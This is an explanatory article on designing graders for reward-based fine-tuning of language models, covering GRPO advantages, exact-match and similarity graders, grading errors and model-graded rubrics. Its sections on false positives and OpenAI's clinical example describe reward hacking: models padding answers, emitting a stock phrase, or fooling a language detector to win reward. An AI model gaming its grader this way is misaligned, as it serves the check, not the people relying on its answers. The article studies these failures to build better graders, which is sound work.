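# Designing graders for reward-based fine-tuning: exact match, partial credit and guessable answers

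## How a grader steers fine-tuning

Reward-based fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a particular task. The model writes answers to prompts, and a program called a grader gives each answer a score, usually from 0 to 1. A training algorithm then changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. OpenAI calls its version reinforcement fine-tuning. Researchers usually call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the score comes from an automatic check. Mathematics and programming are the standard uses, because a program can check a final result or run tests on code, but OpenAI also recommends the method for medical diagnosis and for finding relevant passages in case law.

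The scores are the only information the algorithm gets about what the designer wants. If a grader gives full marks to a bad answer, training makes that answer more likely, just as it would a good one.

### The training loop

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company's guide for developers, works through a task that will serve here too. A fictional company, Copernicus, has a written security policy, and customers send questions about it, such as whether it has a dedicated security team. The model must return two fields: a verdict, which is "yes", "no" or "needs review", and a short explanation. Every row of the training data holds a question together with the correct verdict and a model explanation. These stored values are the reference answers. One round of training then goes as follows:

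1. The trainer takes a prompt from the dataset.
2. The model writes several answers to it. Sampling involves chance, so one answer may give the verdict "yes" and another "needs review".
3. The grader scores each answer against the reference. Here one component compares the two verdicts as text, a second language model rates the explanation, and the grader averages the two results.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights, so that the model becomes more likely to produce the higher-scoring answers and less likely to produce the others.

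The loop runs through the whole dataset, often several times. OpenAI advises starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. The model being trained is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Each round changes those probabilities.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a fixed example answer for each prompt. In reward-based fine-tuning, the model produces its own answer through any reasoning, and the grader uses the reference answer only to score it.

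### From scores to updates

A score of 0.4 may be the best a model can do on a hard prompt but a failure on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) therefore compares answers to the same prompt with one another. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, the DeepSeekMath paper introduced GRPO in 2024, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made it popular, and it now underlies most open reasoning models. OpenAI describes its own step 4 simply as a policy-gradient update, the broader family of methods that includes GRPO.

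For a group of $G$ answers with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, GRPO computes the group-relative advantage of answer $i$, here in the form given by Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*:

$$m = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G}{G}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1 - m)^2 + \dots + (r_G - m)^2}{G}}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

The advantage is the answer's score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage pushes the probability of that answer up and a negative one pushes it down, with a stronger push the further the advantage is from zero.

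Suppose the model answers a prompt eight times and gets it right three times, with a score of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{3 \times 5}/8$, about 0.484. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The three gains and the five losses cancel. Other splits of eight give other values:

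| Right answers out of 8 | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success among seven failures gets more than twice as much push as a success in the worked example does. This matters for grader design because the lone success may be a grading mistake. But Bay and Yearick prove that, for right-or-wrong scores, the update for the whole prompt equals the standard deviation of the scores times the difference between the average right answer and the average wrong one. Other things equal, a group split evenly between right and wrong answers therefore moves the model most.

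The division also means that only the pattern of scores within a group matters. A grader that gives 0.9 to good answers and 0.8 to bad ones produces the same advantages as one that gives 1 and 0. A designer might deduct a tenth of a point for a minor fault, intending only a slight penalty, but the deduction will have as much effect as a full point whenever that fault is the only difference among the eight answers.

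A variant named Dr. GRPO drops the division on the grounds that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect using Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for one model, Llama-3.1-8B. With very large groups, problems that the model solves less than 10% or more than 90% of the time would account for 24.7% of the total update under GRPO and 13.9% under Dr. GRPO. In a simulation with groups of eight, the shares were much closer, at 17.0% and 14.3%. The extra weight helped GRPO reach a 99% success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts in that simulation, compared with 88% for Dr. GRPO. But the simulation used a single adjustable number for each prompt in place of a language model, so it tests the formulas and provides little evidence about how a real model would generalize.

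### Groups with equal scores

If all eight answers get the same score, whether all are wrong, all are right or all get 0.5, every score equals the mean and every numerator in the formula is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which makes the division undefined, so implementations set the advantage to zero by convention. *ExTra* (2026), a paper on exploration in this kind of training, includes a short proof that the reward then contributes no gradient. Only the KL penalty can still act, if the trainer uses one. This separate term discourages the model from drifting far from a reference copy of itself.

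If the model solves a prompt with probability $p$ and its attempts are independent, the $G$ attempts in a group all succeed or all fail with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a group of eight, this probability is below 1% when the model solves the prompt half the time, and about two-thirds when its success rate is 5% or 95%.

Real collections contain many prompts that give no signal. From the success rates recorded in Big-Math, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of prompts would give no signal with groups of eight, and 17% would still give none with groups of 64. On 11.2% of the problems, the model failed all 64 recorded attempts or succeeded on all of them. If its true success rates on those problems are exactly 0% or 100%, no group size would help.

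Logs from actual training runs look worse, if anything. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on MATH, a set of competition problems, with groups of eight. Of its 16,882 training steps, 58.77% produced groups with equal scores, and the share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late. The share also rises in Bay and Yearick's simulation, because prompts that the model has mastered start to come back all correct. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 69% of groups of four gave no signal while a Qwen3.5-9B model trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

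Nie and colleagues also prove that estimating the share of unanimous groups from the average success rate always gives too low a figure. For example, if the model solves half the prompts in a dataset 5% of the time and the other half 95% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight will be unanimous, but the average success rate of 50% would suggest almost none.

This is why OpenAI advises scoring the model on the task before training it. A model with the lowest possible score has no successes to reinforce, and one with the highest has no failures to move away from. The advice is sound, but OpenAI's claim that any score between these extremes provides enough to work with is slightly too broad. A dataset of half impossible and half trivial prompts would score 50% but produce no update under GRPO, so the spread of scores on each prompt needs checking.

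DAPO, another variant of GRPO, works around the problem by discarding unanimous groups and sampling replacements. Larger groups also help but require more sampling. By Bay and Yearick's calculation, a prompt with a 5% success rate needs 69 answers to deliver 95% of the update that an unlimited group would give, while a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11. Nie and colleagues drop the comparison within the group and assign +1 to every right answer and −1 to every wrong one, so that a unanimous group still changes the model. With groups of four, this reached 73.8% on GSM8K, against 28.4% for a standard group-mean method, averaged over seven runs. A check on harder problems had too little data to be conclusive. The GSM8K result does show that unanimous groups produce no update because of the group comparison, not because of reinforcement learning in general. Even without that comparison,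 a prompt the model never solves can only supply examples of what to avoid.

### What counts as a grading mistake

A grader makes a mistake when the score it gives an answer differs from the score the designer would have wanted. A false positive is a reward for an answer that should have received none, such as a faulty program that passes an incomplete set of tests. A false negative is a missing reward for an answer that deserved one. For example, a grader that compares only characters will reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2".

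In the group of eight, one such mistake reverses the sign of the misgraded answer's advantage. If the grader rejects one of the three right answers, that answer's advantage drops from +1.29 to −0.58, and training pushes the model away from a correct answer. If it accepts one of the five wrong answers, that answer's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1.00, and the advantage of each right answer falls to +1.00. A wrong answer that is the only one accepted in its group gets +2.65. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", using "verifier" to mean a grader.

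If the reference answer is wrong, even a grader that works perfectly will reject correct answers and accept wrong ones that match the reference. One study found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of tasks that ask for a database query.

When mistakes fall at random, their effect has a simple form. Write $\rho^+$ for the share of bad answers that the grader rewards and $\rho^-$ for the share of good answers that it refuses. On average the gap in score between good and bad answers shrinks by the factor

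$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, 70% of the signal is left. This figure is exact if the algorithm only subtracts the mean; dividing by the standard deviation introduces another factor. At $J = 0$ the scores carry no information, and below zero wrong answers score higher on average than correct ones.

Systematic mistakes, by contrast, depend on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word, and a model can learn to produce that feature. This leads to reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise the grader's score in ways that do not serve the designer's aim. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the grader was a language model that tended to approve answers opening with a stock phrase of reasoning. By the end, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Some sampled answers contained the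 phrase and scored above their group's average, so the update made the phrase more likely, whether or not the model intended anything by it.

Whether a right answer reached by bad reasoning counts as a mistake depends on what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi treat this as a choice made before grading starts. The answer is a false positive if the reward should reflect valid reasoning, and correct otherwise. In the Copernicus task, for example, a model asked whether the company encrypts stored data might answer "yes" because most companies do, without consulting the policy. Its verdict would match the reference, which is enough if only the verdict on that question matters. But GRPO applies a single advantage to every token of an answer, so it reinforces the reasoning that skipped the policy as much as the verdict. Another question in the dataset asks about data in transit, which the policy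 doesn't cover. The right verdict there is "needs review", so a model that assumes "yes" gets it wrong. OpenAI takes the stricter view and tells developers to make tasks "guess-proof", since a lucky guess rewards whatever reasoning came before it.

### The commercial services in late 2026

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service it designed its grader format for. It stopped accepting new training jobs on 7 May 2026 from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model on its platform, and on 2 July from those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to create jobs from 6 January 2027. OpenAI also plans to shut down its separate evaluation product, including the graders documented for it, on 30 November 2026.

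OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning may already have ended. The guide lists o4-mini as the only supported model, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026. If the shutdown went ahead, customers who can still create jobs have no model left to train this way, although OpenAI has not said this explicitly.

As of June 2026, Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed the method as generally available for o4-mini and by invitation only for GPT-5. Microsoft's graders have the same types and field names as OpenAI's, so examples in that format apply to both.

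On other services, customers tend to write more of the training code themselves. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service where users supply their own training loop and rewards. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers reinforcement learning on open models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi, also with a loop that the customer writes. Waters's *GRPO fine-tuning on Red Hat OpenShift AI* (2026) shows how to train a small Qwen model with GRPO to call software tools correctly.

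## Exact-match graders and the correct answers they reject

An exact-match grader, the simplest kind, gives full reward when the model's answer equals the reference answer and none otherwise. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same answer the same score. Its typical mistake is rejecting a correct answer that the model wrote differently from the reference.

### From output to score

An output usually contains reasoning followed by an answer, so the grader can't just compare the whole text with the reference. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026), an audit of graders for mathematics, divides grading into extraction, normalisation and comparison.

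Suppose the reference is `1/2` and the output ends with `\boxed{ 1/2.}`. The `\boxed` command comes from LaTeX, the standard language for typesetting mathematics, and prompts often ask models to put the final answer inside it. The grader then proceeds as follows:

1. It extracts the contents of the last box, which are a space, `1/2` and a full stop.
2. It normalises this text, removing differences that carry no meaning. Here it drops the space and the full stop.
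3. It compares the result with the reference.
4. The two are equal, so it returns 1. If they differed, it would return 0.

A grader that skipped the second step would reject this answer, and one that looked only for a box would reject "The answer is 1/2". The grader in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) therefore looks for a box first, then for the phrase "answer is", and otherwise takes the last non-empty line. According to Gupta and Joshi, the extraction method alone can change a model's score on MATH by up to 10 points.

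Graders can also compare more than characters. Many math graders convert both answers to numbers and allow a small difference, or use algebra software to test whether two expressions are equivalent. These graders are still rule-based, meaning they follow hand-written rules and don't use a language model to judge answers.

### OpenAI's four string operations

OpenAI's *Graders*, the company's documentation of its grader format, calls the exact-match type a string check. The designer supplies an input (the model's output, or one field of it), a reference and one of four operations. For a Copernicus question whose correct verdict is "needs review", they work like this:

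| Operation | Returns 1 if the input | Output that passes | Output that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| `eq` | equals the reference, including case | needs review | Needs review |
| `ne` | differs from the reference | yes | needs review |
| `like` | contains the reference, including case | Verdict: needs review | Verdict: Needs review |
| `ilike` | contains the reference, ignoring case | Verdict: Needs Review | Verdict: review needed |

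The documentation spells the second operation `ne` in one place and `neq` in another, so a grader is worth checking with OpenAI's validation endpoint before use. On its own, "not equal" rewards almost any answer, so it is useful mainly as part of a larger formula, for example to withhold reward from a placeholder such as "N/A".

A "contains" grader needs no extraction step, but it gives the output "yes, no, needs review" a score of 1 on every question in the dataset, because that output contains all three labels. Under GRPO, this output's advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever another answer in the group fails. Once the model produces such a list, training will make it more likely on every prompt where the model still makes mistakes. Short labels also match by accident. For example, "no" matches the first two letters of "not" in "The policy does not say".

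The order of the two fields also matters with "contains". In an example for grading tool calls, OpenAI puts the expected function name, `get_acceptors`, in the input field and the model's output in the reference field. This makes no difference for equality, but "contains" would check whether the expected name contains the model's output, so a model that wrote only `get` would pass.

The same example compares the function's arguments as text. OpenAI warns that this can give the model too little reward, for instance when it writes `1` where the reference has `1.0`, or abbreviates a state's name.

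### How often rule-based graders reject correct answers

Two measures describe these mistakes. Recall is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, or $1 - \rho^-$ in the earlier notation. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured both for three widely used graders. They sampled problems from four mathematics datasets used for training, had several models answer them, and used GPT-4o to decide whether each answer agreed with the reference. GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. The team also ran the test on WebInstruct-Verified, a general collection that includes physics and finance. For answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong open reasoning model, recall was:

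| Dataset | VERL | Qwen-Math | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| DeepScaleR | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| ORZ-Math | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| WebInstruct-Verified | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 throughout, so these graders seldom accepted a wrong answer. The VERL grader, which mostly matches strings, had an average recall of 86% on the four mathematics datasets, and this is the figure Huang and colleagues give in their introduction. The other two graders also interpret LaTeX and averaged 92% and 93%. Outside mathematics, two of the three rejected more than half of the correct answers.

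One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference gave π/4. Such cases become more common as models improve. The Hugging Face grader's recall was lower for the strongest models in the study than for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to complex problems that only strong models solve and whose answers the rules grade incorrectly. A grader that works well on a model's current outputs may therefore become less accurate as training improves the model.

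Xin's audit tested four graders without any model, by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or swapping one LaTeX command for another that prints the same fraction. Any rejection was therefore a false negative, and nobody had to judge the answers by hand. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The lowest figure came from one configuration of Math-Verify, the Hugging Face library in the table above. The library's default configuration accepted 79.9%, and the two configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites.

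Trivial differences in whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures in the default configuration, which accepted `\frac{1}{2}` but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Another grader never misjudged a rewrite but returned no verdict on 12.7% of them. In training, a missing verdict can have the same effect as a rejection. OpenAI's service, for instance, gives a score of 0 when a custom Python grader raises an error.

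These percentages don't show how often a real model loses reward, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often. Xin also scored each grader only on the kinds of rewrite it is supposed to handle. The top score, 95.2%, went to a grader that tidies strings and compares them. It rejected every unreduced fraction, such as 2/4 for 1/2, but its score excludes those rejections.

Strict string comparison can lose little reward on real outputs. In Xin's second study, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 24,998 mathematics problems eight times each. Strict comparison gave an average reward of 0.247, about 6% lower than the 0.263 from the most flexible set of rules, because most answers were plain and neatly boxed. Strict comparison did much worse on 5,556 answers that Xin chose partly because graders disagreed about them, matching the human label on 75.9%. Normalising spaces and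 LaTeX commands raised this to 89.5%.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each problem in Big-Math four times. They collected the 226,000 answers that a rule-based grader, Prime Verifier, marked wrong even though they were boxed as required. Two language models then judged these answers again, and both considered 87,000 of them correct. That is 38.5% of the rejected answers and about a tenth of all the model's responses, although the paper's abstract describes the 38.5% as a share of all responses.

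Xu and colleagues found that words in the answer or the reference were the most common reason a correct answer was rejected, ahead of formatting and notation. One reference read "Any odd number of participants" and the model answered "odd". In another case the reference was the interval (−∞, −5) and the model wrote k < −5. Xin's result differs because Xin rewrote mostly mathematical expressions, while Xu and colleagues looked at what a model actually wrote. A grader can easily remove stray spaces and full stops, but no short list of rules will cover every way to phrase an answer in words.

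Some of the 87,000 false negatives are also debatable. Xu and colleagues' examples include 1.3% where the reference answer is 1.27%, and 85.71 where it is 600/7. A designer who wants the exact value would be right to reject both.

Answers with more structure are also hard to grade. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained models to produce equations, sets, matrices and similar objects, and found the Math-Verify library "surprisingly fragile" on them. OpenAI's o3 model was right in 94% of the 168 cases where it disagreed with the library. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that researchers have moved towards training data with short, easily checked answers because they want to avoid such errors.

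Training only on problems with easily checked answers can also hurt a model's performance on harder-to-check ones. Xu and colleagues used Prime Verifier to train two Qwen2.5-7B models, one on 5,000 problems with easily checked answers and the other on 5,000 problems from Big-Math whose answers the rules often misjudge. On a test of hard-to-check problems, the first model scored 53.0% and the second 58.6%, even though the verifier had rejected many of the second model's correct answers during training.

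### What wrong rejections do to training

If a grader rejected 14% of correct answers at random, $J$ would be 0.86 and training would mostly just slow down. In practice, the rejections depend on how the model writes the answer, and eight answers to the same prompt tend to look alike. Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between grading errors within a group, so eight answers average out the errors only about as well as 1.7 independent ones would. Part of the correlation may reflect how hard each prompt is, which Xin didn't separate out.

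When a grader rejects every correct answer in a group, the group produces no update. Xu and colleagues often saw this early in training. The rule-based grader found no correct answer for 50% of prompts, but when language models rechecked the answers, that fell to 35%. So for roughly one prompt in seven, the model had solved the problem but learned nothing from it. These were mostly hard prompts, where correct answers are rare and most useful.

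Xu and colleagues trained a small language model, TinyV, to recognise correct answers that the rules rejected. They ran it only on rejected answers, which added 6% to the computation. Qwen2.5-7B learned faster, and its average score over four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics version, the average rose from 57.2% to 60.0%.

For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the average gain came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the team had picked because rule-based graders misjudge their answers. The score there rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the other three benchmarks improved by 0.2 points on average. The specialised model gained 1.6 points on those three. The training problems were known to cause false negatives, which favours TinyV. But the other three benchmarks used Prime Verifier for scoring, which works against TinyV because a correct answer in an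 unusual form still counted as wrong.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on less selective data. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 55.0 on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with rules alone and 57.3 when a second model rechecked the answers the rules rejected. Longer training didn't close the gap. The gap was larger with training on WebInstruct-Verified, where the rules accepted only 47% of correct answers. There, the model scored 41.4 with rules alone and 45.0 with rechecking on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Both studies suggest that rejecting correct answers lowers the final result by a few points, and by more where the rules are poorly suited to the answers.

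A model can also learn to avoid the rejections. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, with errors deliberately added to an otherwise perfect grader. In one run, the grader rejected every correct answer whose text contained `\[`, the LaTeX marker that opens a displayed formula. The model first stopped using the marker, then learned the arithmetic, and ended up performing about as well as it did without the grader error.

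In a more extreme run, the grader rejected all correct answers written in English. A Qwen model switched to Chinese, while an OLMo model kept writing in English but inserted repetitive words that caused the language detector to make errors. Both then improved at arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi mention a milder case in which models learned to append `\boxed{}` to satisfy Math-Verify. Some of an early rise in training score may therefore come from formatting.

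These results look more benign than those of Xu and Huang, probably because Egashira's models could avoid every rejection by changing their format. No general change of format will lead a model to write "Any odd number of participants". Egashira and colleagues point out that if a grader rejects every answer in some domain, the model gets no useful signal there and can't improve.

*MiroMind-M1* (2025), a report on an open model for mathematics, argues that rejecting correct answers can also teach a model to reason inefficiently. Its model was trained with an improved version of Math-Verify and wrote much shorter solutions than a rival, Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview. The comparison is weak evidence about the grader because the two models' training methods also differ.

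### Wrong answers that rules accept

Gupta and Joshi note that the paper on PRIME, a method for training reasoning models, called exact match unhackable. This is partly true of plain string equality, because only the reference string earns the reward. But the model may still have guessed that string, which is a serious problem when few answers are possible. The looser rules that designers add to avoid rejecting correct answers can also accept wrong ones.

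Numerical tolerance is a good example. One of the graders in Xin's audit accepts an answer $a$ for a reference $r$ if

$$\frac{|a - r|}{|r|} \le 10^{-4}$$

The answer 501 fails against a reference of 500 because it is off by 0.2%, while 10,001 passes against a reference of 10,000 because it is off by exactly 0.01%. In the audit, the grader rejected every off-by-one answer it judged when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more. Accepting an off-by-one answer may be fine for a measured length, but it is wrong for a count, such as the number of ways to seat some guests. A reader could not infer the threshold from the average error rate of 16.0%.

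Models can learn to exploit a wider tolerance. Egashira and colleagues tried grading rules that accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the correct one. By about step 50, the grader accepted nearly all of the model's wrong answers. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the groups gave little signal and the model stopped improving at exact arithmetic. The team also tried accepting errors on only one side of the correct value. This rule accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Huang and colleagues measured near-perfect precision on a fixed set of answers, but a grader may not stay that precise once a model trains against it.

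### Where exact match fits, and how to repair it

Exact match is the right choice when a correct answer has only one acceptable form, such as an invoice number, a diagnosis code or a label from a fixed list. A near miss is useless here, since an invoice number with one wrong digit belongs to a different invoice. In one of its examples, OpenAI requires an email address to match exactly but allows small misspellings in the person's name.

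Some answers can be written in several ways but converted to a standard form. SMILES, a text notation for molecules, allows both `CCO` and `OCC` for ethanol. A grader can convert both strings to a canonical form with RDKit, a chemistry library that OpenAI makes available to Python graders, and compare the results.

For most other tasks, the first fix is structured output, which requires the model to return named fields in JSON. The grader can then read the verdict field directly, without extraction rules. If the format also restricts that field to "yes", "no" and "needs review", the model can't return a variant such as "Needs review" or a list of all three. In OpenAI's system, the parsed fields are available only if the designer has specified a response format.

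Where the field can hold free text, a few lines of Python can normalise it and compare it with several accepted references:

```python
def clean(text):
    return " ".join(text.lower().split()).rstrip(" .")

def grade(sample, item):
    answer = clean(sample["output_json"]["verdict"])
    accepted = [clean(a) for a in item["accepted"]]
    return 1.0 if answer in accepted else 0.0
```

The `clean` function ignores case, extra spaces and final full stops. The `accepted` column of the training data might hold "needs review" and "requires review". The grader gives credit only if the whole answer equals one of these entries, so "yes, no, needs review" scores 0.

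Each normalising rule should remove only differences that don't matter for the task. Ignoring case is safe for these verdicts, but it would also accept a password or a case-sensitive product code with the wrong capitalisation. A rule that deletes units will accept "5" for "5 m", which may be what the designer wants, but it will also accept "5 km".

Listing several reference answers works when the designer can foresee the alternatives, such as "CA" and "California". There is little evidence on how much this helps in training. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which adding equivalent answers brought only a slight improvement, but the reward in that study was the model's probability of producing the reference, not a string comparison. No list could cover every correct explanation or summary, so grading those requires a similarity measure or a language model.

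## Graders that accept different wording

To score free text, such as the explanation in the Copernicus task, a grader can measure how closely the answer's wording resembles the reference, or it can use a language model to judge whether the two mean the same thing. Measuring similarity takes little compute and gives repeatable scores, but it gives too little credit to a synonym that shares few letters with the reference. A language model can often identify such synonyms, but the policy may learn to write answers that it scores too highly.

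### Text similarity

OpenAI's format offers eleven similarity metrics. `fuzzy_match` uses edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. BLEU, GLEU and six versions of ROUGE measure how much the texts overlap in words or word sequences. According to Microsoft, METEOR also accounts for synonyms and paraphrases. Cosine similarity compares numerical vectors that a separate model computes from each text, but OpenAI offers it only for evaluation, not for training.

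A common way to turn edit distance into a score between 0 and 1 is

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{L}$$

where $d$ is the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced, and $L$ is the length of the longer text.

Suppose the reference is "beta-thalassemia major", a blood disorder that leaves patients dependent on transfusions, and the model answers "beta-thalassemia minor", which is largely harmless. Both texts have 22 characters and differ in two of them, so their edit-distance similarity is 1 − 2/22, or 0.91. Their word overlap is 0.67, because two of the three words match. "Cooley anemia", an older name for beta-thalassemia major, is a correct answer but scores below 0.3 on edit distance and zero on word overlap. If both answers appear in the same GRPO group, training favors the wrong disease over the right one.

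Some metrics also ignore extra words. The token-set ratio in RapidFuzz, the text-matching library that OpenAI provides to Python graders, gives full marks whenever one text contains every word of the other. If the reference is "gout", "not gout" scores 1, and so does a list of ten diseases that includes gout. In the Copernicus task, a model could insert "not" into the reference explanation and still get full marks.

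Similarity works better for misspellings and small variations in names. For example, "gallstone ileus" scores 0.97 against "gall stone ileus", while exact match would give zero.

### Model graders and rubrics

A model grader is a language model with a prompt that tells it how to score. The prompt has placeholders, which the training service fills with the reference and each sampled answer. In OpenAI's format, the grader returns a list of reasoning steps and a number. The service clips the number to the allowed range and substitutes 0 if the result isn't a number.

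The rubric is the part of the prompt that assigns a score to each kind of answer. OpenAI's simplest example gives 1 for an exact match, 0.5 for an answer somewhat similar in meaning and 0 for anything else. A rubric for the Copernicus explanations might give 1 for citing the right passage and drawing the right conclusion from it, 0.5 for reaching the right conclusion without citing a passage, and 0 for contradicting the policy.

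OpenAI recommends checking a rubric on answers that experts have already ranked, to see whether the grader puts them in the same order. Checking the order makes sense because GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt.

### OpenAI's clinical-answer experiment

OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), a worked example for developers, applies both approaches to the same task. The model, o4-mini, read a patient description and had to answer a question with a single phrase, such as a diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI randomly chose 100 training cases and 100 test cases from 9,169 suitable questions in a public dataset.

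The first grader compared strings:

$$\text{score} = 0.85 \times \text{fuzzy} + 0.15 \times \text{exact}$$

Here "fuzzy" is the token-set ratio, and "exact" is 1 for an identical string and 0 otherwise. o4-mini averaged about 0.58 on the training cases before training, and the reward stayed flat during training with this grader. OpenAI concluded that the signal "wasn't rich enough", but the signal could also be wrong. "Beta-thalassemia minor" scores 0.77 when the reference is "beta-thalassemia major", while "valproic acid" scores only 0.46 when the reference is "valproate", which OpenAI treats as the same drug.

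OpenAI then switched to a model grader, GPT-4.1, with a rubric that added up points. An answer could earn 0.15 for matching the reference exactly, 0.35 for being a clinical synonym, 0.35 for belonging to the same disease family and 0.15 for sharing a term. A completely unrelated answer lost 0.10. Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the answers weren't getting more accurate. The model being trained had started to pad them with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. Where the reference was just aspirin, for example, it specified chewable aspirin with a dose and added nitroglycerin. It had been told to give exactly one phrase, but the rubric had no penalty for extra text, and each addition made a match more likely.

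The revised rubric placed each answer at one of six levels:

| Relation to the reference | Clinical value |
|---|---|
| Same concept or accepted synonym | 1.00 |
| Same concept, harmless difference in a modifier | 0.85 |
| Same disease or drug family, wrong subtype | 0.45 |
| Same organ system, different disease or treatment | 0.30 |
| Partly shared mechanism | 0.10 |
| Unrelated | 0 |

The clinical value counted for 90% of the score and edit similarity for 10%, with a deduction of 0.05 if the answer left out an important word such as "acute". OpenAI also put worked examples in the prompt. This rubric puts the earlier cases in the right order, with "valproic acid" now earning about 0.95 and "beta-thalassemia minor" about 0.50.

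The prompt still contains mistakes. It gives the edit similarity of "valproate" and "valproic acid" as 0.82 instead of 0.54. Another example scores "pancreatitis" against "acute pancreatitis" without the deduction for the missing "acute". These errors change the scores only slightly, but there is little reason to ask a language model to calculate edit similarity when a few lines of code would do it exactly.

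After training with the revised rubric, o4-mini's average on the test cases rose from 0.667 to 0.719, a gain of about five points. All three test runs of the trained model beat all three runs of the original. But OpenAI measured the gain with the same grader it had trained against, so some of it may come from o4-mini learning what GPT-4.1 scores highly rather than giving better medical answers. No clinicians checked the scores; OpenAI checked the grader with another of its models, o3, and acknowledges that a real application would need expert review. The gain is also smaller than the variation in o3's scores on the test cases, which was six points across three runs.

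OpenAI also lists some of the trained model's errors and shows the distribution of its scores, presenting both as output of the revised grader, but the numbers fit the old string formula. For example, "carotid duplex ultrasound" gets 0.5525 against "carotid doppler", which is exactly 0.85 times their token-set ratio of 0.65. If the whole distribution comes from that formula, the trained model scored slightly lower on it than the original model. That isn't necessarily bad, because the formula tracks meaning poorly, but the revised grader's scores would then be the only evidence of improvement.

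### Asking a model only when the rule rejects

A hybrid grader applies rules first, then has a model recheck only the answers the rules reject, as in TinyV. Huang and colleagues built their hybrid grader from the Hugging Face grader and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model.

The rules alone accepted 93.5% of correct answers to DeepScaleR problems. The small model alone accepted 77.4%, partly because it generated too much reasoning on easy cases. The hybrid accepted 96.8%, because the model accepted about half of the correct answers that the rules had rejected. Precision fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.6%.

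Training with this hybrid gained 2.3 points over rules alone but took 25.7% longer, while TinyV achieved similar average gains with only 6% more computation. One likely reason for TinyV's smaller overhead is that it outputs only "True" or "False", while Huang's model writes out its reasoning first. Xu and colleagues also built a version of TinyV that reasons before answering, but found it too slow to be practical in training.

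A hybrid grader rewards every wrong answer that either of its parts accepts, so adding a model to a set of rules can only make grading more lenient. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, compared a strict set of rules with an 8-billion-parameter model in an audit of 400 responses. Whenever the two disagreed, the model had accepted an answer that the rules rejected. A hybrid would therefore have returned the same verdicts as the model, including the credit it gave to unfinished work. The researchers kept the rules. When they compared the rules with a frontier model instead, most disagreements were over correct answers that the rules couldn't parse. A hybrid therefore seems worthwhile only if its model can accurately judge the answers that the rules reject.

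*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) presents a different way to combine rules and a model. Its method, HERO, uses the model to give finer scores but ties them to the result of the rule-based check. This limits what a policy can gain by exploiting the model's errors, but some of the harm remains when the rules reject a correct answer.

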